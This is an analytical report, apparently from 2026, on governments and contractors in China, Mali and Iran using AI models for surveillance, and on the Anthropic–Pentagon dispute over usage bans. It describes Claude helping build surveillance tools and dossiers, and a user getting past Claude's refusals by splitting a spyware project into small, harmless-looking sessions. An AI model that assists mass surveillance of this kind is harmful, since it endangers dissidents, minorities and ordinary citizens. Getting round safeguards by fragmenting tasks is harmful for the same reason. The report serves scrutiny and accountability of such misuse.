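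1. It compared accounts on different platforms to find those that belonged to the same person, and mapped who knew whom.
2. It profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause.
3. It scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic.
4. It translated the replies as they arrived and advised the user on what to write next.
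5. It formatted the results for someone higher up, whom Anthropic suspects was a case officer, the person who manages informants.

The messages offered payment for information about the units, and the exchanges lasted several days. The profiles also noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, information that only someone who can call on the police there could use as a threat.

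Many governments, including China's, seek informants in armed groups they consider dangerous. But to find a few candidates, the user had to search the messages of everyone in those groups. The user also located Uyghur businesses, monitored Uyghur journalists abroad, and planned to have large numbers of accounts report the journalists for supposed violations. Separately, the user drafted bids to sell surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices.

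The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude replaced a translator, a regional specialist and the person who would have checked their work. The user had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who reviewed the messages for dialect, military terms and psychology. A model may miss mistakes when it reviews its own text, and the user could not have noticed them either. The Israeli army had a similar problem when commanders who knew no Arabic read machine translations of phone calls. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

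### Sorting social media users by politics

S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a vendor that Anthropic describes as apparently Israeli-Singaporean, had an account that used Claude to label social media posts in batches of about 25. The platform linked to S2T was a commercial product, and its likely customers were in the Gulf. It sorted the people who wrote the posts into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. For Iranians abroad, it also recorded whether they supported or opposed their government.

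The output was a briefing in formal Arabic, styled as a government report. It broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended messages to counter unwelcome views. The customer also used Claude to write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic found more than 255 invented accounts. It banned the customer in June 2026, while the system was still a pilot, and does not think anyone had used the invented accounts in a real operation.

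Sorting posts in this way costs very little. Suppose each post takes 60 tokens, each batch needs 500 tokens of instructions, and Claude writes 80 tokens about each poster. At the 2025 prices of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, a batch costs:

2,000 input tokens × $1 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,000 output tokens × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.012

Processing a million posts in 40,000 batches would cost $480. A human analyst who spent 30 seconds on each post would need more than 8,300 hours, which would cost about $417,000 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed.

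The labels would contain many errors. If 5% of 100,000 users opposed a government and Claude judged 90% of both supporters and opponents correctly, it would find 4,500 of the 5,000 opponents and wrongly label 9,500 supporters as opponents. About two-thirds of the people on the resulting list would be supporters. In an exile community where half opposed the government, the same error rate would produce a list that was 90% right. The labels' confidence ratings would help little if Claude was overconfident. Irony and quotation also make political posts hard to label, because someone who repeats a slogan may be mocking it.

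A score for political sensitivity, by contrast, has no correct value apart from what officials consider sensitive. The contractor who scored news articles could satisfy a client by matching the client's judgement. Officials can therefore find such scores useful even when the scores are unfair to the people they concern.

### How Anthropic identified the users

Anthropic used prompts, account data and public sources to infer who the users were. It states a level of confidence for only some of its conclusions.

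| Operation | Likely user | Stated confidence | Main clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| News briefings | Contractor with government clients | Medium | Regular output, official terms and formats |
| Religious dossiers | Intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government | None stated | Choice of targets, official templates, a user who claimed to be a state information security officer |
| Police briefings and the list of ten | City police unit, police academy user, local state security bureau | None stated | Official terms and formats, a VPN server shared in two of the three cases |
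| Recruitment in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Chinese-language work, choice of targets |
| Sorting of Gulf and Iranian users | S2T or someone acting for it | None stated | Match with a leaked company brochure |

The low rating for Syria concerns whether the user was a contractor or worked directly for a state security agency. Anthropic is more confident about the user's alignment with the Chinese government. A shared VPN server, which hides where a user connects from, is weak evidence by itself because a commercial VPN has many customers.

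Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed most of these findings. In October 2026, Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, published *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, which points out that all the cases it discusses came from Anthropic. The S2T case has better support, including a leaked brochure.

### What OpenAI found

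OpenAI's reports provide a partial check, since its investigators looked at different accounts on a different model. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying the company had not uncovered such a tool before. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users who wrote in Chinese, worked during business hours in mainland China and apparently typed their prompts by hand. They used ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which showed announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities.

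They also wanted help with the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to sales pitches that ChatGPT edited, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. ChatGPT also debugged the code, which mostly specified Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta, for analysing the posts. OpenAI could therefore see people building and advertising the tool but could not tell whether it ran. It banned the accounts under rules against "communications surveillance" and unauthorised monitoring, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

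OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and publicity for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would have compared transport bookings with police records and warned the authorities when certain people travelled. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Such a system would have to check ordinary travellers' bookings to find the people on its list, so it would be mass surveillance even if every warning were correct.

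In both cases the users asked for documents rather than the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government had used either tool. Other users asked ChatGPT to investigate people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which did not answer either question.

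OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported on accounts that used the vocabulary of China's public security system. The users asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public opinion from protests, petitions, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

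Both companies found people in China doing political monitoring as part of what looked like ordinary office routines. These people wanted translations, reports and proposals more than any advanced capability. Both companies found apparent officials as well as sellers of monitoring tools. The two companies' findings mention Uyghurs, Falun Gong, petitioners and Teacher Li.

Most of the users in OpenAI's cases wanted help designing or selling a surveillance system, while several in Anthropic's were running one on Claude every day. OpenAI described its 2025 cases as a "limited snapshot" of individual use, not large-scale adoption by institutions. A year later, Anthropic concluded that AI had become part of the security bureaucracy. Practice may have changed in between, as models and agents improved and Claude Code made it easier to automate a whole task. The companies may also have found or published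 different kinds of cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the users it banned were increasingly combining several models, so each company may have seen only part of an operation. Neither company offers its models in China, so the officials they caught had got around that restriction. Neither company's findings would include colleagues who used a Chinese model on their own computers, and there may be far more of those colleagues.

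### Whether AI replaced teams of analysts

Anthropic's boldest claim, made in its summary of trends, is that the religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account of the case mentions one operator with four lines of work, but gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly total. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic learned about the former teams. If a user mentioned them in a prompt, the claim depends on that user's reliability.

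The volume of output also makes it unclear what counted as an investigation. Even 2,000 a month would be about 95 per working day. One operator working eight hours would have five minutes for each, enough to skim a finished file but not to check its sources. Ten people would have 50 minutes for each. Either most of the investigations were short digest entries, or the office had more staff than the case suggests, or hardly anyone checked what Claude wrote.

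OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had the model polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. According to one status report, 300 people worked on these operations in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. These teams reportedly already used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. The user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, among those they had tried.

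The 300 people do not disprove Anthropic's claim, because much of their work was not analysis. They ran fake accounts, filed false complaints to get critics removed from social media, and combined online harassment with in-person police work. In one incident the user described, officers arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a tweet in support of Taiwan. Officers still have to make such an arrest even if a model helps find the tweet. An agency that saves time on analysis might also move its analysts to this kind of work instead of dismissing them.

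The officials had reason to exaggerate in these status reports to their superiors. OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all the claims. It found fake accounts, hashtags and a website that matched some of the claims, but nothing that confirmed the number of staff.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said individual employees and contractors can now automate work that used to require teams, and that they are "automating parts of the job". The cases support this fairly well. One person covered several religious communities in many languages, and another kept up conversations in a dialect without being able to read it. But the evidence does not show that any security service employs fewer people, or that its files are as accurate as those its analysts used to write.

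### The same targets at lower cost

Klein also told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Tibetans, Uyghurs, Falun Gong members and Hong Kong democrats were under surveillance long before chatbots existed. The users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Anthropic's most powerful models.

The evidence that targets have not changed is partly circular. Anthropic attributed several operations to the Chinese government because the targets matched its known priorities, so it is not surprising that those operations had familiar targets. If a security service used Claude to watch an unexpected group, such as the customers of a failed bank, investigators might mistake the work for market research.

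Faster analysis can also change whom the state watches within a group it already targets. If an analyst needs two days to write a file, a religious affairs office will probably cover bishops but not teachers. It can cover both if a file takes five minutes. This could explain why the targets included a college instructor and other private citizens, but Chinese police also monitored ordinary believers and petitioners before they had language models. Without a count of files from earlier years, nobody can tell how many of these people would have escaped attention without language models.

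*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that the Citizen Lab researchers urged AI companies to do more about disclosure and notification. A warning could help an activist in Vancouver, who might change a route or ask the local police for protection. Warning the ten citizens in China would be riskier because the police may already be reading their messages.

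## Coding assistants and surveillance software in Mali and Iran

The Chinese officials and contractors mostly gave Claude posts and articles about the people they were watching. A consultant in Mali instead used it to write software, which then processed phone traffic without Claude. Security units in Iran used Claude both to help build tools and to analyse social media posts.

### Surveillance code and ordinary code

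A programmer can build a database using made-up records, such as an invented subscriber and their invented calls. A model can therefore help write an interception platform without being given real calls or names, and a safeguard that scans for personal data or political language may find none. The finished program can also run every day without the model, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to summarise a dissident's posts must return to it for the next dissident.

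Most of the requests resemble ordinary work, because phone companies, banks and delivery firms need similar programs. The table compares parts of the Malian platform, as Anthropic describes them, with commercial software.

| Part of the platform | Similar commercial software |
|---|---|
| Call and message records | A phone company's billing system |
| Recognising a voice on a new SIM card | A bank's voice check for telephone customers |
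| Watch lists tied to an area | A delivery firm's alert when a van reaches the depot |
| Flagging encryption and VPN use | An office network monitor |
| Matching people with state registries | Identity checks when someone buys a SIM card |
| Written dossiers | A customer summary for call centre staff |

Surveillance software and its ordinary equivalent differ mainly in whose data they hold and who is allowed to see it. A programmer can ask a coding assistant why a search takes forty seconds without mentioning either. An investigator who can see the whole project is more likely to recognise its purpose, because file names and comments may mention an intelligence agency or a national registry.

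### Lakana 360

In 2026, Anthropic found that a single subscriber had relied mainly on Claude to engineer a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali's capital, who worked with the state intelligence service, ANSE. *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Al-Monitor, adds that the consultant used Claude Code.

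Lakana 360 covers all three of Mali's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. That is roughly one per inhabitant, although many people own two and young children own none. Lakana 360's lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. A call record normally contains both phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and the mast that carried it, which gives the phone's rough location.

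People who want to avoid monitoring often buy a new SIM card. Lakana 360 counters this by comparing voices. As with face recognition, searching a large database produces false matches. Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, comparing one caller with the voices on 25 million SIM cards would return about 25 false matches. Nobody has published the platform's actual error rate.

The platform also flags people who use encryption or a VPN. An interception system generally can't read encrypted messages, but it can often detect that someone is sending them. Such a flag is useful only if it singles out a small group. WhatsApp encrypts every message, so flagging all its users would include a large share of the country's smartphone owners.

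Another function infers secret meetings, presumably from phones that are in the same place at the same time. In a city, one mast may serve thousands of phones, so the function could falsely report many meetings in a busy market. Officers can also tie a watch list to an area on the map. The platform matches people against records in the national biometric civil registry and other state registries, and a language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

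Anthropic writes in one passage that the consultant directed Claude to generate these dossiers. Elsewhere it says that Claude designed the software and that the platform used only local models, which run on the agency's own computers. The most likely explanation is that Claude wrote the dossier component and a local model writes the dossiers.

Errors in these files could be dangerous. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups.

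### The warrant check

According to Anthropic, Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid this requirement. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* describes a 2019 Malian law that lets investigators search computers and copy data in criminal investigations. The law also covers real-time interception and requires service providers to cooperate. Most of the 25 million SIM cards are not connected to any criminal investigation.

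Software can enforce a warrant rule by refusing to run a search until the officer enters the details of a court order. Lakana 360's dossier component originally had a warrant requirement, but the consultant's project then reclassified it as a "national pipeline", with the requirement off by default and no limit on how long the agency could keep the data. Anthropic says the requirement was dropped at "the operator's request", but "the operator" could mean the consultant or the agency.

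Removing the check made the law easier to ignore. An officer who has to enter a court order must either obtain one or make one up, and a fake order leaves evidence for a later inquiry. Without the check, lawful and unlawful searches may look the same in the system's records.

This was one of the few changes whose purpose a model might have recognised, but the request was still ambiguous because programmers often switch off permission checks during testing. Refusing this one request would also have achieved little, since the consultant could probably have changed the setting by hand. Claude would have had to stop helping with the whole project to make a real difference.

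With unlimited storage, data collected now can affect people years later. The Israeli army typically kept its recordings of Palestinians' calls for about a month. In Mali, someone who joins the opposition in 2035 may already have a file from 2026, when the agency had no reason to be interested in them.

### Why the ban did not stop the platform

Anthropic banned the consultant's account and added ways to detect similar projects. The ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude but did not affect Lakana 360, which the agency had already installed on its own premises.

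The consultant had written the software with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, but the software itself used local models. This division suits an intelligence agency because designing a national platform requires a strong coding model, while a weaker model can summarise call records, and running it locally keeps the agency's data away from a foreign company. The developer of the hosted model can therefore intervene only while the customer is still building the software.

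The ban could later make it harder to repair the platform and to adapt it when phone companies change their equipment. But the consultant can look for another assistant. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models.

Because the consultant used Claude on Lakana 360, Anthropic was able to investigate the account and publish what it found, though too late to stop the platform. Anthropic would have had no account to investigate if the consultant had used an open-weight model from the start.

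### Iran's Arman system

In Iran, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links, with high confidence, to paramilitary domestic security organisations. Both units recorded what they collected in Arman, a central case-management system that receives information from provincial units. A person's file contains their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

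One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It gave Claude the source code for Arman's back end, which stores and processes the data, and had Claude build a web interface for it. The other unit, in the city of Qom, also built extensions to Arman. The two shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to solve the same technical problems and make the system easier to use. They fixed the awkward central software themselves, whereas an office would normally have to wait for headquarters or hire a contractor to do it.

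The larger organisation claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Over 250 working days, that is about 26 people a day, or less than one for each of Iran's 31 provinces. Human staff could manage this without a language model, so the figure gives little indication of how much Claude increased the organisation's output. It may also be inflated, because the organisation was describing its own performance.

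The same organisation analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A person would need almost 1,300 hours to read that many tweets at 30 seconds each. The organisation used social network analysis, a method that maps which accounts reply to, repost or mention one another. An account with many connections stands out, but it may belong to a journalist whom both sides quote. The organisation also asked Claude to assess what it regarded as opposition sentiment.

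Anthropic does not report what happened to the owners of the 39 accounts. Iranian police may be unable to reach the owners who live abroad but might still reach their relatives in Iran.

The Qom unit used Claude mainly for programming. Its most important product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, which a member of the unit used to collect people's identities in bulk from large social networks. It is unclear whether the unit ran the extension only in its own browsers or also persuaded other people to install it. The disguise would make more sense if other people were meant to install it.

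Claude also helped the unit build tools that linked phone numbers and messenger accounts to real people, a fake page for stealing national identity details, and a program for mass-reporting Telegram accounts. Other officials used the unit's tools to profile Iranians. One programmer can therefore equip many officials who have never used a language model, and those officials keep the tools even if the programmer's account is banned.

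### Profiles of Israelis and a platform for tracking vehicles

Another Iranian user had Claude build an automated tool for researching people online, then used Claude to run it on hundreds of individuals in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The tool added public information to the user's existing list, which included people inside and outside the Israeli government and Jewish organisations abroad.

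A foreign intelligence service may have a specific reason to research an Israeli official. But someone listed because they work for a Jewish community organisation is under surveillance as a member of a group, like the religious leaders in the Chinese files. The tool resembles the dossier-writing agent that Paleka and colleagues built.

Another Iranian account used Claude to design parts of a domestic platform that combined licence plate recognition with the interception of phones' identifiers. A plate identifies a car's registered owner, who may not be in the car. A phone that repeatedly appears near the same car probably belongs to someone who travels in it. Police could combine the two kinds of data to identify passengers as well as owners, for example when friends drive to a protest together. Anthropic describes the design work but does not report that Iran put the platform into use.

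The same user built software to analyse a private Telegram group of 244 members and the connections between them. The group's messages had been exported from Telegram only that day, so the analysis could have informed decisions while the conversation continued. The user also gathered public information on American warships in the region, which is military intelligence rather than surveillance of a population.

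### What Claude refused to write

Claude refused many requests that stated a harmful purpose but was less consistent when the user asked for a piece of software. The table includes a separate Iranian user who built spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Some of the pages advertised tools for getting around internet censorship, so they were designed to attract people who wanted to avoid state control.

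| User | Requests Claude refused | Requests Claude carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Malian consultant | None reported | Design and engineering of Lakana 360 |
| Two units using Arman | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many surveillance tools, Arman's web interface, analysis of tweets |
| User profiling Israelis | None reported | Building and running the research tool |
| User building the vehicle platform | None reported | Parts of the platform, analysis of the Telegram group |
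| User building spyware | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same work, divided into small tasks |

The last case shows most clearly that Claude's refusals depended on how much of a project appeared in a single session. Anthropic says the user divided the project into individually harmless web development tasks, and that its safeguards worked less well across many small sessions. For example, a login page is an ordinary request, but it can be used to steal passwords if other code sends them to someone else, and the user can request that code in a separate session.

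A coding assistant that refused all work on interception would also refuse engineers who are legally required to do it. Since 1994, for example, American law has required phone companies to build networks that can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The code for copying one suspect's calls may differ little from the code for copying everyone's. The number of people covered and the absence of a warrant check are better signs of mass surveillance, but a model can detect these only if they appear in the part of the project it is working on.

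### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) attributes its account of Lakana 360 to the company and quotes no reply from ANSE, the phone companies or the Iranian government. AFP's summary of the Malian case includes no reply either. Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* likewise presents the Iranian operations as Anthropic's findings. Intelligence services rarely comment on their methods, so their silence does not confirm these claims.

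Some coverage also changed Anthropic's claim. Traoré (2026) wrote in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude*, an article for a Senegalese news site, that ANSE was reportedly using Claude to monitor 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build the system that does the monitoring. Readers who missed the difference might think the ban ended the monitoring.

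As in its other cases, Anthropic could see what the consultant built with Claude but not how the agency uses it. Anthropic writes that Lakana 360 "monitors" roughly 25 million SIM cards, while AFP calls it "capable of monitoring" them. AFP's wording is safer, because 25 million may be the total number of SIM cards on the three networks. To capture calls, the agency also needs a connection to those networks, and it is unclear whether the phone companies provided one willingly. Technicians at the companies could clarify this, but talking would put them at serious risk.

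The evidence for Arman is somewhat stronger than a user's description alone, because one unit gave Claude the system's source code. But no outside evidence comparable to the leaked S2T brochure supports the Malian or Iranian findings.

### What the platform would have cost without AI

Anthropic gives no budget for Lakana 360 and doesn't say how long the consultant worked on it. The rough comparison below is between ten engineers working for a year and one consultant working for a year with Claude. These staffing figures and the salaries are assumptions. The subscription is priced at $200 a month, the cost of Anthropic's most expensive individual plan in 2025.

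| Who writes the software | Cost of one year |
|---|---|
| Ten local engineers at $2,000 a month each | $240,000 |
| Ten foreign contractors at $10,000 a month each | $1,200,000 |
| One local consultant at $2,000 a month, with Claude | $26,400 |

On these assumptions, Claude cut the cost of programming by a factor of 9 compared with local engineers and 45 compared with foreign ones. But a state could have afforded any of the three. Equipment might cost more than the programmers. If the agency kept every call, and Malians talked as much as Villasenor assumed, a year of audio from 25 million SIM cards would fill 82.5 million gigabytes. Storing it would cost about $4.1 million at the 2011 disk price he used, although disks have become cheaper since.

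Finding ten engineers may have been harder than paying them, because they would have needed to understand telecoms, databases and speech processing, and be willing to work for a security service accused of abductions. Any of them could also have later talked to a journalist, as Israeli intelligence officers did about the archive of Palestinian calls.

The usual alternative is to buy a finished system. CybAfrique, a newsletter on African cybersecurity, cites reports that the former government of Mauritius bought tools from the vendor Verint and connected them to the national phone company's network at four sites. The tools could intercept communications and analyse speech. The newsletter doesn't give the price, and vendors rarely publish prices.

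Buying a surveillance system also involves a seller whom other governments can regulate. The European Union requires export licences for many interception systems, so an official can block a sale before the equipment leaves the country. No official makes that decision when someone subscribes to a coding assistant. The consultant in Bamako needed an account, and nobody had to approve an export because the surveillance system didn't exist until the consultant built it.

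## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

Unlike the consultant in Bamako, who needed only a subscription to use Claude, the US military obtained it under negotiated terms. These banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the government could do this.

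### The 2025 agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the department's use of AI.

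Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always contained the two bans, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a danger. While they were in force, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

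Anthropic had little technical ability to enforce the bans. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court therefore called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

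### The ultimatum and the order to federal agencies

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

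Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

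The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and excluded the company from supplying national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that contractors could therefore keep using Claude in their other work. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

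### A lawful search that could breach the policy

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered illegal. If so, Anthropic's ban would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance.

American intelligence law defines surveillance mainly by how the government obtains information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for instance, gives four definitions of "electronic surveillance", which cover acts such as intercepting a call or installing a listening device. None covers the analysis of records that an agency already holds. In ordinary English, though, compiling a file on a stranger's movements is surveillance, wherever the records came from.

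Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that AI can combine the scattered records that agencies buy without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

Suppose a military counterintelligence office buys a month of phone location records for the region around a naval base, covering two million phones. An analyst asks a model which phones stopped near the base at least five times, where their owners sleep and work, and whose routines look unusual. The model finds 40,000 phones that made those stops and writes a profile of each owner. Most of the owners are sailors' relatives, delivery drivers and people who live nearby.

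Under the government's view of purchased data, the office has broken no law, because it intercepted nothing, the broker sold the records voluntarily, and protecting a base from spies is a legitimate purpose. But the model has compiled files on 40,000 people whom nobody suspected of anything. This is mass surveillance as this report uses the term, and it closely resembles what Amodei described. Anthropic could reasonably treat the search as a breach of its terms, even if every court considered it lawful.

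The ban would still leave some cases open to dispute. Amodei wrote that he supported the use of AI for lawful counterintelligence, and neither of his statements defined "mass". If the analyst had asked only for phones that visited both the base and a particular foreign consulate, the model might have returned three, but it would still have searched the movements of two million people to find them. The Pentagon complained, fairly, that its analysts could not always tell in advance which searches Anthropic would object to.

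### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump issued his order. The company published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

Under the first version of the agreement, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This limit applied "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws, orders and directives. The wording forbids very little that the law allows. Monitoring that follows the Pentagon's own rules is arguably constrained, and none of the listed authorities clearly prohibits the military from buying location data. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argued that the agreement allowed domestic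 surveillance.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) added that the government could change the policies listed in the contract. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extracts support this for autonomous weapons, where they cite a directive by its date, but they cite the laws and orders on surveillance without dates.

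On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced that its agreement with the Pentagon would now say the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also agreed that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which covers the gap Amodei had complained about. This wording is more specific than "mass surveillance of Americans" because it names purchased data and does not require the surveillance to be on a large scale.

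The weakness of a ban on "deliberate" surveillance is its emphasis on intent. Tech Policy Press asked how the ban would apply to information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally, as part of a larger dataset. EFF called "deliberate" a red flag because agencies often rely on incidental and purchased data to avoid stronger privacy rules. In the naval base example, the Pentagon could say it was looking for foreign spies and did not intend to monitor the delivery drivers.

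| Terms | Would they allow the search around the naval base? |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Yes, on the government's view of purchased data |
| OpenAI's first version | Probably, if the search followed the Pentagon's own rules |
| OpenAI's addition of 2 March | Disputable, because the profiles use purchased data but the Pentagon could call the monitoring incidental |
| Anthropic's ban | Probably not, although "mass" is undefined |

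"U.S. persons" is also a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents, but not a foreign student or a tourist whose phone appears in the same records.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Using them would require what Sam Altman called "a follow-on modification" to the contract, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This limit is easier to apply than the wording on surveillance because it depends on who the customer is rather than what the customer intends. But parts of the military that are not intelligence agencies also buy personal data. Special Operations Command, for example, bought location records from a Muslim prayer app.

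### Eight companies accept lawful use

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no limits on surveillance. The individual contracts may contain some, as OpenAI's does. The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor, and that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil in five months.

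The military therefore still had access to language models after Anthropic's refusal. Replacing Claude took work because Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. But the search around the naval base would not require the best model. Conventional software can find the phones, and even a modest model can summarise where each one went. NVIDIA, one of the eight suppliers, also publishes open-weight models. Unit 8200 could likewise move its archive elsewhere when Microsoft suspended its services.

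The refusal may still have influenced what the Pentagon accepted from others. Amodei's statement on 26 February drew attention to purchased data. OpenAI's first terms did not mention such data, but four days after the statement OpenAI had a clause about it. The public criticism is the most likely reason for the change, and much of it concerned the problem Amodei had described. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

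The government continued some dealings with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. A supplier with a clearly better product has more power to insist on terms, at least until competitors catch up.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier of national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert the systems through that supplier. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power, but challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

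| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | The 2010 law | The 2018 act |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures | 8 April: three judges declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

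Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The usage restrictions had existed for two years, and no one called them a security risk until the Pentagon did so after the dispute reached the press. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond and had skipped steps required by law. For example, Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

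The Pentagon's technical argument also changed during the case. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company could build hidden restrictions into a later version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

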